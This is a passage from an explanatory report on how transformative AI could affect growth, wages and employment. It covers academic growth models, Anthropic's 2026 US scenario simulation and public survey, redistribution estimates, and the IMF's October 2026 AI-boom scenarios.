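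The 18 percent figure depends heavily on the assumption that A is 0.5, which has little to do with AI. It means that each unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year once labour no longer limits output. Subtracting 0.1 for depreciation and 0.04 for people's impatience, then dividing by 2 for their reluctance to postpone consumption, gives 0.18. If A were 0.3, the same calculation would give 8 percent. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. Even so, Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a simulation from 2026, uses this model and Korinek's article as benchmarks for its most extreme case.

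The model also leaves out much of what would make such a transition painful. It assumes that everyone who wants work can find it at the market wage, and that a single representative household owns all the capital. That household gets richer even as its wages collapse, but someone with no savings would have only the wage. In an extension with workers of different skill levels, Korinek and Suh find that a shrinking group at the top could earn ever more while machines devalue everyone else's work, which an average wage would hide.

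### Scarce materials, automated research and protected jobs

Three further extensions change what happens to wages. The first adds a factor in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. The 2024 paper gives it a weight of 10 percent in production. Doubling both capital and labour then raises output by about 87 percent instead of 100 percent, so each round of investment earns less than the one before. Eventually people stop adding capital, while automation continues.

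Adding a fixed factor, such as land or minerals, is enough to reverse the reassuring result for business as usual. Wages then peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarce, even though there are always tasks that machines have not yet learned. However, this version holds the general level of technology, A, constant, and better technology could produce more from the same land or minerals.

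In the second extension, A does improve, because AI also automates research. Growth then becomes explosive, reaching infinity in finite time, once the following number is above one:

(share of research tasks automated) ÷ [(1 − share of production tasks automated) × (1 − θ)]

The parameter θ describes whether new ideas get easier or harder to find as knowledge accumulates. If θ is −2, the economy needs eight times as much research to keep technology growing at the same rate each time the level of technology doubles. In that case, if machines can do 60 percent of research tasks, growth explodes once they can do more than 80 percent of production tasks. No economy can have infinite output, and Korinek and Suh expect fixed factors to eventually hold back both production and research. The result is therefore better read as a sign that growth would keep accelerating until something outside the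 model stopped it.

In this extension, wages rise without limit along with output, although the labour share falls. A worker who produces no more than a machine can still earn a high wage if machines become extremely productive. In their review of the literature on full automation, Trammell and Korinek likewise conclude that wages could rise or fall, depending partly on how important natural resources are. The wage collapse in the 2023 article is therefore less certain than the fall in the labour share.

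However, the formula for the explosion assumes an elasticity of exactly one. At that value, a task that people still do slowly does not cap output, because enough of the other tasks can make up for it. Economists who doubt that AI will make growth explode mainly dispute this assumption.

The last extension adds jobs that society reserves for people, such as priests, judges and lawmakers. If there are enough of these "nostalgic" jobs, labour remains scarce even when machines could do everything. A government could get the same effect by slowing automation. In the 20-year scenario, a government that wanted to maximise wage growth would start to hold automation back in about year 14, and wages would then keep growing instead of collapsing. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would lose almost all of the output that full automation would have made possible.

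### Tasks that resist automation

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, uses the history of computing to make the case for slow growth. In an article summarised in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet its user is not 100 million times more productive, and the American economy kept growing at about 2 percent a year. Jones attributes this to weak links in the chain of production. He writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which one. Growth accelerates only when machines can do the vast majority of such tasks.

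Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much this matters. If AI became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software is about 2 percent of GDP, so with an elasticity of 0.5, infinitely good software would raise GDP by about 2 percent. For mental work, which they put at a third of GDP, their preferred elasticity of 0.3 gives a gain of only 18 percent.

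"Nothing else changed" is a strong condition because it assumes that the people who used to do the mental work don't take up other work. If they and their equipment moved to the remaining tasks and were just as productive there, the gain would be nearly 80 percent. That is probably too optimistic, since an accountant can't immediately rewire a building. Even 80 percent would be a one-time gain, and the remaining tasks would still limit output.

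The elasticity matters even more. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the gain from 18 percent to 50 percent, and at 0.75 output more than triples. At one, the gain is infinite. Much of the disagreement about AI and growth is therefore about this parameter.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the whole economy, with automation of both production and research, under two calibrations. In the first, machines everywhere improve relative to people as fast as they have in American private business since 1950. Growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and incomes become infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

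The paper is a preliminary draft from March 2026, and its authors warn that the numbers may change. By July, a talk by Jones had prompted a blog post, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), which gives a 2040 growth rate of 13 percent in the fastest case. The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then, mainly because automation could come earlier than Jones assumes.

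The historical evidence is also weaker than the precise figures suggest. No statistical agency records how many tasks machines take over each year, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it, a measurement they call "heroic." Their estimates imply that machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum drops to 0.1 points. The slow calibration depends on this gap, so it should not be treated as the scenario that history supports.

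Jones and Tonetti also disagree with Korinek and Suh less than their headline results suggest. Both models have an elasticity below one, and in both growth takes off if machines eventually do everything. The main difference is how they set the speed of automation. Korinek and Suh assume that machines can do all tasks in 20 or five years, while Jones and Tonetti use historical trends to project how long that would take. A reader who expects AI to break with those trends can accept the weak-link argument and still expect one of Korinek's AGI scenarios.

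In Jones and Tonetti's model, the weak links that slow growth also protect workers. If 3 percent of tasks can never be automated, labour eventually receives nearly all income, because only the work that people must do is still scarce, and growth falls to about 0.5 percent a year. If machines can do everything, growth explodes and all income goes to capital. A finance ministry that relies on wage taxes would have a secure tax base but little growth in the first case, and almost no tax base in an enormously rich economy in the second.

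In the slow calibration, growth is almost identical for the next 75 years whether or not some tasks always require humans. That question separates Korinek's scenarios, and it would be nearly impossible to answer from growth statistics during that time. In the fast calibration, the growth paths diverge within a few decades.

### Research that feeds on itself

The argument for explosive growth starts with AI research, where AI can help improve itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which better AI systems add to the effective number of researchers, who then produce still better AI systems. Earlier technologies had similar loops. For example, faster chips run better tools for designing chips, but people still did much of the work between those steps.

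Research also has weak links, which Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, models in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025). In his model, AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it can do, how well it does them, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold the others back. Suppose machines can do half the tasks in a field at the same cost as people, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. If machines become 100 times better at their half, the same budget produces about 3.3 times as much progress. If they become infinitely better, it produces only four times as much.

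By then most of the budget goes to people, so making the machines smarter has little effect, while expanding the range of tasks they can do has much more. If machines could do nine tenths of the tasks infinitely well, the budget would buy 100 times as much progress, and if they could do all of them, people would no longer limit progress. The model therefore supports neither side by itself. It implies that a cancer laboratory that still has to run trials on patients will speed up much less than a field where AI can do nearly everything.

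AI software research may be such a field. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which progress in one area of research makes research in other areas more productive. AI software might help design better chips, for example, which would then run more AI researchers. Higher output also pays for more research, which raises output further. Growth explodes if these two feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

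In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that growth becomes infinite within six years if AI fully automates software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. The result assumes the full automation of software research, so it is not a forecast for 2032. They also find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. This is consistent with Benjamin Jones's model, in which the effect of a bottleneck disappears once machines can do the last human task. But the conclusion then depends on how quickly AI automates the last few tasks, and Charles Jones doubts that it will do so quickly.

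Computing power may limit AI progress more than human labour does. Researchers need it to run experiments, and they need data to train new systems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists slow growth in either as a reason software progress might slow. A million automated researchers could write a million proposals for experiments overnight, but if their company only has enough chips to test a thousand, the number of chips limits their progress. More chips require factories, electricity and construction workers, so the loop would have to extend well beyond software.

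Korinek co-wrote the 2026 paper, and his work has moved towards this view. In the 2023 article and the main version of the 2024 model, the pace of automation came from outside the economy, much like Moore's law, and automated research was an extension. Trammell and Korinek thought automating research would speed up a transformation but might not cause one by itself. In the 2026 paper, automated AI research sets off the explosion, and only a little automation is needed elsewhere.

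This paper changes how Korinek's three scenarios relate to one another, but because it works out the conditions for explosive growth, it does not replace the probabilities he gave them in 2023. The 20-year and five-year scenarios originally differed only in speed, which was fixed in advance. If AI research can accelerate itself, an economy could spend years on the 20-year path and then switch to a path closer to the five-year one, leaving a government much less time than it had planned for.

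## A calibrated simulation of the US economy to 2030, and what the public expects

In the growth models above, wages depend largely on how fast machines take over tasks, and economists choose that speed in very different ways. Anton Korinek and Charles Jones, who chose it differently in earlier papers, have since built a model together that lets readers choose for themselves. They wrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* with Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory, and the AI developer Anthropic published it in September 2026. The simulation is calibrated, meaning that its authors took as many numbers as they could from US economic data, and it runs month by month to the start of 2030. Anyone can change the inputs in the online version, Anthropic's scenario explorer *What will our economic future look like?*

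Anthropic sells the technology whose effects it is modelling, and some of the data come from its own customers. But the paper includes its equations, so critics can rerun the simulation with other assumptions. Eighteen outside economists commented on a draft, including Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who has published some of the lowest estimates of AI's effects. Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the results, and it lists several of their criticisms as unresolved. The paper gives no probabilities for its three scenarios: modest, substantial and extreme change.

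### Seven inputs

The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive workers, who are 62 percent of the total, have management, professional, sales or office jobs. All other workers, such as electricians, cooks and drivers, do work that AI does not affect. The division is rough. For example, nurses count as cognitive workers because healthcare practitioners are in that group, yet the explorer gives nursing as an example of a job that displaced coders might move into.

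Five inputs describe AI and how people use it. Suppose a law firm reviews 1,000 contracts a year and AI could help with any of them. Contract review then counts toward the share of tasks affected. If the lawyers use AI for 400 of the contracts, diffusion is 40 percent. The gain per task is how much cheaper each of those 400 reviews becomes. If AI completes 300 of them without a lawyer, the automated share is 75 percent, and the other 100 reviews are augmented. The fifth input is how much new work for people appears for each task automated. At 0.25, automating 300 reviews would create 75 tasks of similar size, such as auditing the AI's decisions.

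The other two inputs describe how hard it is for a laid-off lawyer to find different work. The search discount is how much an hour of job hunting outside one's own group counts relative to an hour inside it. At 0.17, the value that fits ordinary American job changes, an hour the lawyer spends looking for work as an electrician counts 17 percent as much as an hour spent looking for another office job. Growing occupations advertise each month for a share of the extra workers they need, and the posting speed is that share.

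| Input in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks affected | 20% | 30% | 50% | Range of a 2024 study that rated what AI could do; 14% in mid-2026, from work use of Claude |
| Diffusion | 20% | 40% | 60% | Assumption; 10% in mid-2026, from a Census Bureau survey of firms |
| Gain per task (logarithm) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 | Assumption; 0.30 to 0.45 in mid-2026, from field trials and leading firms |
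| Automated share | 50% | 75% | 90% | Assumption; about half of Claude chats and three quarters of its use through other software look like automation |
| New tasks per task automated | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | Assumption; about 0.5 in the US from 1987 to 2017 |
| Search discount | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 | US job changes for 0.17; otherwise assumption |
| Posting speed per month | 10% | 25% | 50% | Assumption |

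The gains are natural logarithms, so a gain of 0.30 makes a task 35 percent more productive, 0.45 makes it 57 percent more, and 0.80 more than doubles its productivity.

The scenarios start from data, but almost everything about 2030 is an assumption, and even the starting points required judgement. In late 2025, 18 percent of firms used AI, but most of them used it for few tasks and only some of the time, so the simulation starts with diffusion at 10 percent. Other measures give much higher figures. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, cites an index from the payments company Ramp, in which 56 percent of businesses were paying for AI in August 2026. The index counts a firm even if it has only one subscription, so it is weak evidence of how much of the firm's work AI does.

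The share of tasks affected and diffusion matter only through their product, the share of all work done with AI. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told NPR in September 2026 that he expects AI to improve very fast but to spread more slowly than people think. Combining the extreme scenario's share of tasks affected (0.50) with the modest scenario's diffusion (0.20) gives 10 percent of work, less than the substantial scenario's 12 percent. Someone can therefore expect extremely capable AI by 2030 and still expect fairly ordinary economic statistics.

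Employers outside the cognitive occupations post jobs fastest in the extreme scenario. This counteracts the other inputs and keeps unemployment in that scenario lower than it would otherwise be.

### The productivity sum

In the substantial scenario, AI affects 30 percent of tasks and people use it for 40 percent of the work in them. Each piece of work it touches has a gain of 0.45. The model weights tasks by their share of wages, and wages are 60 percent of the economy's costs, so the effect on total factor productivity is:

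0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

This is about 3 percent. The sum is an approximation that works best for small changes, and the exact answer is 2.9 percent. The sum leaves out the automated share because a saving raises productivity by the same amount whether AI replaces the worker or helps them. The automated share does affect who receives the money.

This calculation applies Hulten's theorem, which holds that when one part of the economy becomes cheaper, total productivity rises by the saving times that part's share of spending. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) used the same method and reached a much smaller estimate. MIT Sloan reports that Acemoglu expected AI to do only about 5 percent of tasks profitably within ten years. On that basis, Acemoglu put the productivity gain at no more than 0.66 percent over the decade. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*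 puts the corresponding rise in GDP at 1.1 to 1.6 percent.

In the modest scenario, the gain Acemoglu estimates arrives early and is complete by 2030. That gain is 0.6 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.30, or about 0.7 percent. Anthropic notes that OECD estimates are of the same order.

For the substantial scenario, the main benchmarks are forecasts that banks and consultants published in 2023. Goldman Sachs predicted that AI would raise global GDP by 7 percent, according to an Acemoglu passage quoted in Sex, Drugs and Economics' *Daron Acemoglu expects only a tiny macroeconomic impact of AI* (2025). Anthropic also places work from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, at this level. That is doubtful, at least for Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), which follows Acemoglu's method and projects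 a GDP gain of only 1.5 percent by 2035. The extreme scenario goes beyond all of these forecasts, and its benchmarks include narratives such as AI 2027 and the AGI models described above.

Much of this range comes from multiplying three assumptions. From the modest to the extreme scenario, the share of tasks affected grows by a factor of 2.5, diffusion by a factor of 3 and the gain per task by a factor of about 2.7. No single difference is implausible, but together they make the productivity gain 20 times as large.

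### Why owners of capital gain first

Productivity in the substantial scenario is about 3 percent higher in 2030 than it would be without AI, but GDP is 8.3 percent higher. Most of the difference comes from investment, which gives the economy nearly 14 percent more capital. Because capital earns about 40 percent of income, this adds more than 5 percent to output. Higher unemployment lowers output by about half a percent.

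Firms want this capital because automation moves spending from payrolls to machines. Suppose a company pays its staff $100 to process a batch of invoices, and AI can do it for $64, as a gain of 0.45 implies. The payroll falls by $100, of which the company saves $36 and spends $64 on computers and software. If AI could only do the job for $95, the company would still switch and the staff would still lose $100, but the economy would gain only $5.

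Chips and data centres take time to finance and build, and while they are scarce their owners can charge more. The model captures this with the elasticity of capital supply. Anthropic sets it at 3, so the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the price of renting capital. Between them, wages and that rental price have to absorb the whole productivity gain:

0.6 × rise in wages + 0.4 × rise in the rental price of capital ≈ 0.032

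If investors supplied unlimited capital at the old rental price, the second term would be zero and wages would rise by more than 5 percent. In the substantial scenario, the rental price rises by 4.6 percent, so wages end up only about 2 percent above their path without AI.

Wages fall below the path without AI when the rising cost of capital more than offsets the gain. For the substantial scenario, the paper's approximate formula puts the turning point at an elasticity of about 1.3. For a given amount of automation, wages are also more likely to fall if the gain per task is small. With a gain of 0.10 instead of 0.45, the same set of formulas puts wages nearly 2 percent below the path without AI, even with the elasticity at 3. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this "so-so" automation, in which machines take over work that they do only slightly more cheaply.

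### Results for 2030

| Outcome in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP above the no-AI path | – | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, relative to no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| All other wages, relative to no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | 0% | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
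| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Net return on capital per year | 6.5% | 6.6% | 7.0% | 8.3% |

In the modest scenario, AI gives the economy about ten months of extra growth spread over four years, which would be hard to notice in national statistics. In the substantial scenario, growth passes the 4.7 percent that the United States reached in 1999, at the height of the dot-com boom. The labour share falls by four percentage points in four years, almost as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980, but unemployment stays within its normal range.

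Wages in the two groups diverge because their work is complementary. If AI makes it cheaper to design a building and get a permit for it, developers put up more buildings and need more electricians, while architects' offices need fewer people. Pay in those offices should fall, but in the model it moves only halfway to its new level each year, so firms lay people off in the meantime. Some become electricians or care workers, but in the extreme scenario people lose office jobs much faster than other employers hire them. Unemployment reaches 12 percent, compared with a peak of just under 10 percent after the 2008 financial crisis.

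Growth of 15.4 percent a year, if it lasted, would make the economy ten times larger in 15 years. Nolan reports that the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas dismiss predictions of double-digit growth in the next decade. Moll, who commented on the draft of Anthropic's paper, thinks such growth would require several things at once, including automation that spreads faster than ever before, enough demand for all the new output, and AI that improves itself. According to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll and a partner bet $240,000 against $60,000 from three people who think that US GDP per head will grow by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. Moll would lose the bet by early 2030 in the extreme scenario.

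Almost all of the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027, so GDP figures will be a poor guide for the next year. The inputs could be a better guide. Korinek says in *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) that the next year or two will show how fast AI's capabilities, diffusion and productivity gains are growing, though Brown adds that other economic shocks could hide the early signs. Planners who watch the labour share should follow its changes rather than its level, because the model starts from a conventional 60 percent, while Brown reports a record low of 53 percent for the second quarter of 2026.

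### Two settings that change the picture

Anthropic reran the model with other values for the elasticity of capital supply, which nobody has measured for an AI boom. The GDP and wage percentages below are relative to the path without AI.

| Elasticity of capital supply | Substantial: GDP | Substantial: average wage | Extreme: GDP | Extreme: average wage | Extreme: labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
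| 1 | +6.4% | −1.6% | +21.3% | −9.2% | 41.2% |
| 3 (main results) | +8.3% | +2.1% | +32.4% | +9.7% | 45.2% |
| 6 | +9.1% | +3.7% | +37.2% | +18.3% | 46.9% |
| Unlimited | +10.0% | +5.6% | +43.3% | +30.1% | 49.1% |

GDP rises in every row, but the average wage can rise or fall, so the direction of the wage result is much less certain than the fall in the labour share. The authors acknowledge that 3 is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply, but they chose it because AI runs largely on computing equipment, which companies can finance worldwide and build in a year or two. If power stations, grid connections or chip factories take longer, the rows near the top are more realistic, and workers do worse than in the main results.

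The other setting is how slowly cognitive wages adjust. In the extreme scenario, if wages adjusted immediately, cognitive workers would earn 42 percent less than without AI, but only 2.6 percent of them would be unemployed. If wages adjusted so slowly that half the gap remained after seven years, 24 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed, while those who kept their jobs would earn 2.8 percent more than without AI. Total unemployment would be 15 percent. Evidence on people who stay in their jobs suggests very slow adjustment, because employers rarely cut pay. Evidence on new hires suggests faster adjustment. Anthropic chose a value in between, arguing that wages fall more readily when a shock is large and obviously permanent.

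Given this trade-off, a government that protected pay in exposed occupations would concentrate the losses on the smaller group of people who lose their jobs, while letting pay fall would spread the losses across the occupation. The model can't show which is better, but it suggests that office workers could be worse off even if unemployment stayed low.

### What 10,980 Americans expect

Anthropic also wanted to compare its scenarios with public opinion. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults from 11 to 23 August 2026. It asked five questions that match inputs to the model, rather than asking people to predict GDP or unemployment. Anthropic then calculated what economy each person's answers implied.

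The first question listed eight tasks and asked when AI would do each as well as a skilled professional. The tasks ranged from routine business emails, bookkeeping and tax returns to running an online business without employees and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. The median respondent expected AI to do six of the eight that well by 2030. To convert this into a share of tasks affected, Anthropic multiplied 6/8 by 0.95, because some cognitive work will still happen in person, and then by 0.62, the share of work that is cognitive, which gives 44 percent.

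| Question | Median answer | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Which of eight tasks will AI do by 2030? (share of tasks affected) | 44% | 20% to 59% |
| For how much of what AI can do will people use it at work? (diffusion) | 40% | 22% to 61% |
| How long does a suitable task take with AI? (gain per task) | 0.44, about a third less time | 0.09 to 1.02 |
| Will AI do the work alone or with a person? (automated share) | 47% | 25% to 65% |
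| How long will a displaced worker take to find a job in a new occupation? (search discount) | 0.064, about 8 months | 0.025 to 0.111, about 20 to 5 months |

Anthropic ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who answered all five questions about 2030. (Morning Consult asked some respondents about 2027 instead.) The median result was GDP 8.6 percent above the path without AI and unemployment of 4.6 percent, which is very close to the substantial scenario. But people disagreed widely, and the GDP gain ranged from 3 to 19 percent for the middle half of respondents. In the explorer, about 10 percent of respondents fall near the extreme scenario.

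The results match the substantial scenario partly by coincidence. The typical respondent expects more capable AI than that scenario assumes but less automation, and these differences offset each other. Anthropic also used the scenario's values for everything the survey did not cover, including new tasks and the supply of capital, which pulls the results towards it.

A more serious problem is that answers about AI capability depend on how the question is framed. Employed respondents also estimated how much of their own working time would go to tasks that AI could do about as well as they could by 2030. The median among cognitive workers was 27 percent, while the list of eight tasks implied 71 percent. People apparently find it easier to imagine AI doing someone else's job than their own. If Anthropic had used the 27 percent figure, the share of tasks affected would have been about 17 percent,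 below even the modest scenario, and the productivity estimate would have been more than 60 percent lower.

Respondents estimated how much time today's AI saves, but Anthropic uses their answers as the gain in 2030, which leaves out any improvement they expect. About 30 percent said that AI saves no time on a task that suits it, and 49 percent said that it at least halves the time. Some of the disagreement is about what AI can already do. For example, 24 percent of adults thought AI could already build and maintain a working software product, while 27 percent thought it never would. The survey is useful evidence of what voters might support or fear, but it doesn't make the substantial scenario more likely.

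### What the model leaves out

The model's most important omission for workers outside offices is robots. It assumes that AI affects only cognitive tasks, and it stops at 2030 largely for this reason. Capable robots would raise GDP further, but they would also compete with electricians and drivers, whose wages rise by a third in the extreme scenario because machines cannot replace them. Displaced office workers would then have fewer jobs to move into.

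Research feedback would also raise growth. In the model, a richer economy spends more on research, but this adds only 0.6 percent to the stock of ideas by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. New ideas do not improve AI in the model, so it cannot produce the explosive growth that Davidson, Korinek and colleagues describe. According to the explorer, the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, but the model includes such AI only through the large gains that its authors assumed. The authors call their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound, and more than one reviewer thought it too small. According to Fortune (2026), McCrory accepts that standard models allow for something like a singularity if AI automates innovation, but he does not expect it as soon as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has predicted.

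Weak demand would push the other way. The model calculates how much the economy can produce and assumes that someone will buy it. But a laid-off accountant stops eating out, the restaurant cuts staff, and unemployment spreads to people whose work AI never affected. GDP would then be lower and unemployment higher than in the table, especially in the extreme scenario. The model also omits the demand for construction and equipment created by building data centres, which has the opposite effect while the building lasts.

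Financial crises and recessions would reduce output and employment. An investment bust would also make capital scarcer, which is probably bad for wages, judging by the tests above. A catastrophe caused by AI could outweigh every gain in the table. Brown notes that three Anthropic researchers warned of an existential threat the night before Brown's article appeared. That makes this a strange risk to leave out of the company's most extreme scenario, even if an economic model has no good way to include it.

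Governments might cushion the losses with retraining and income support, or they might speed up adoption. Brown also mentions opposition to data centres and demands to pause AI development, either of which could slow growth and displacement.

The model also treats everyone within a group alike. A displaced worker who finds a job in the other group immediately earns that group's wage, so a former analyst earns as much on a building site as an experienced electrician. Studies of layoffs find that displaced people who get new jobs lose 10 to 20 percent of their pay, with the largest losses among those who change occupation. Some reviewers instead questioned whether exposed occupations will shrink at all, since cheaper legal or software work might attract enough new customers to keep everyone employed.

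The model's omissions could make its GDP projections too high or too low. For workers, more of the omissions would do harm than good. Robots, weak demand, financial trouble and lost skills would make outcomes worse than the model shows, while good policy or unexpectedly strong demand for human work would improve them.

### How much redistribution would workers need?

In the extreme scenario, labour receives 45.2 percent of an economy that is 32.4 percent larger than it would have been without AI. Labour's income is therefore equal to 59.8 percent of the no-AI economy (0.452 × 1.324), almost exactly the 60 percent it would have received without AI. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, uses this to support a broader argument that a falling labour share need not mean falling labour income.

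The economist Alex Tabarrok summarises this argument in *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), which calculates how far the labour share could fall over ten years without making total labour income lower than it would be without AI. If AI raises annual growth from 2 to 5 percent, the share could fall from 60 to 45 percent. At 10 percent growth, it could fall to 28 percent.

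A huge AI boom can require only about twice as much redistribution, as a share of GDP, as a very small one. In a case based on Acemoglu's views, growth is 2.1 percent and the labour share falls to 56.6 percent, so workers would need a transfer of 2.7 percent of GDP to be as well off as they would be without AI. In a case based on Amodei's views, the labour share falls to 22.9 percent, but growth is 10 percent and the transfer needed is 5.3 percent of GDP.

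These sums combine all workers. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, total pay in cognitive occupations is 31 percent lower than without AI, while other workers gain nearly as much money as cognitive workers lose. Owners of capital receive essentially all of the economy's net gain, and their income rises by 81 percent. Keeping cognitive workers' income on its earlier path would cost about 9 percent of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined. No country has compensated people on this scale for technological change, according to the paper.

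Tabarrok considers this too pessimistic. An occupation such as accounting can shrink as older workers retire and young people train as nurses instead, so many workers never have to switch. This helps over ten years, but Tabarrok concedes that it would do little by 2030, when the scenario's losses have already occurred. Governments could also tax consumption instead of wages. With a labour share of 45 percent, shifting taxes worth 5 percent of GDP from wages to consumption would leave workers better off by 2.75 percent of GDP. But someone who has lost a job pays no tax on wages and still has to buy food, so the change would help workers who still have jobs, who need it least. Tabarrok agrees that the unemployed would need direct payments.

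The historical precedents are also only partly comparable. Tabarrok cites US unemployment benefits, which reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, and Britain's compensation to slaveowners after abolition, at roughly 5 percent. The first was little more than a quarter of the 9 percent required here. The second was a one-time settlement with property owners who had political influence, whereas displaced workers would need support for years. Both cases show that a government can find the money quickly, but they do not show that it would choose to spend it on displaced workers.

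Tabarrok's argument also depends on fast growth, and he accepts that redistribution becomes very difficult if AI sharply reduces the labour share without such growth. Anthropic simulated a case like this. It combined the substantial scenario's capabilities, diffusion and gain per task with the extreme scenario's automated share and search discount, and assumed no new tasks and a capital elasticity of 1. GDP was 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but total labour income fell by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of no-AI GDP. Restoring cognitive workers' income would have taken 84 percent of the GDP gain.

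## The IMF's macroeconomic scenarios for the AI boom

In the October edition of the *World Economic Outlook* (2026), staff at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world economy, simulated three scenarios for the AI boom: strong returns, supply bottlenecks and a market correction. Each scenario departs from an IMF forecast that already includes AI, whereas Anthropic's simulation compares the United States with an imaginary version of itself that has no AI.

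### A forecast and departures from it

In October, the IMF's baseline, or ordinary forecast, was for the world economy to grow by 3.1 percent in 2026 and 3.4 percent in 2027. The staff base it on assumptions about things they can't predict well. They assumed that governments would keep to their established policies and that oil would average $95.74 a barrel in 2026. They also assumed that the Strait of Hormuz, a shipping route that the war in the Middle East has closed, would reopen in March 2027, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). Kurtenbach (2026) reports in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* that the baseline also assumes the boom in AI demand will moderate.

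To build a scenario, the staff change part of the baseline, such as the productivity gain from AI or the price of technology shares, and use a model of the world economy to calculate how the change spreads through investment, trade, prices and interest rates. They then report the difference from the baseline. If world output rises from 100 to 110 over three years in the baseline but only to 108.9 in a scenario, the IMF would report that output is 1 percent lower, although it has still grown by 8.9 percent. Some errors cancel out in this comparison. If the oil assumption is wrong, it is wrong in both runs, so the difference between them may still be about right.

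The results don't measure AI's whole contribution, because the baseline already includes an AI boom that cools without a crash. Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, estimates in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026) that AI could add about half a percentage point to world growth each year for a decade, or about 5 percent in total. In the most optimistic scenario, long-run output is only about 1 percent above the baseline. The two figures are compatible if the baseline already includes most of AI's benefit, or if Georgieva assumes a more successful technology.

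The figures below come from *专访IMF研究部世界经济主管* (葛, 2026), an interview with Deniz Igan, who leads work on the world economy in the IMF's research department.

| Scenario | What changes | World GDP relative to the baseline | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong returns | AI raises global TFP by 0.8% in ten years | +0.6% by 2029, nearly +1% in the long run | Little extra inflation |
| Supply bottlenecks | Asian hardware suppliers can't meet demand | +0.2% by 2029 | US inflation 0.4 points higher by 2028; US policy rate about 0.7 points higher |
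| Market correction | US shares fall 20% and borrowing gets harder | −1.1% by 2028 | GDP down 1.8% in the US and 1.7% in Asia's AI suppliers |

The IMF presents these as scenarios rather than forecasts and does not say which is most likely.

### When the productivity arrives on time

In the strong-returns scenario, companies build more AI infrastructure than in the baseline, and other firms adopt AI faster. Two thirds of the productivity gain comes in the first five years. Output rises by more than productivity in that time, partly because of the extra investment, as in Anthropic's model.

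The timing also determines what happens to prices. A data centre under construction uses electricians, concrete and power equipment that other projects need, but it doesn't yet help anyone produce more. This is a demand shock, which pushes prices up. Once firms use the data centre to produce more with the same staff, there is also a positive supply shock, which holds prices down. In this scenario, the supply shock comes soon enough to offset most of the demand shock's effect on prices.

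The United States and Asia gain the most. According to 中国证券报's *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026), China's GDP is 0.7 percent above the baseline by 2029 because of domestic investment and the country's central place in Asian supply chains. A global gain of 0.6 percent equals about two months of growth at the rate the IMF expects in 2027.

### When the hardware runs short

In the bottleneck scenario, companies spend as much money on AI but get less for it. A cloud company with $1 billion to spend on chips can buy 20 percent fewer if the price rises by 25 percent. Its recorded spending is the same, but it has less computing power to offer, so productivity gains come later. A government that tracks AI investment only in dollars could easily mistake this scenario for one with strong returns.

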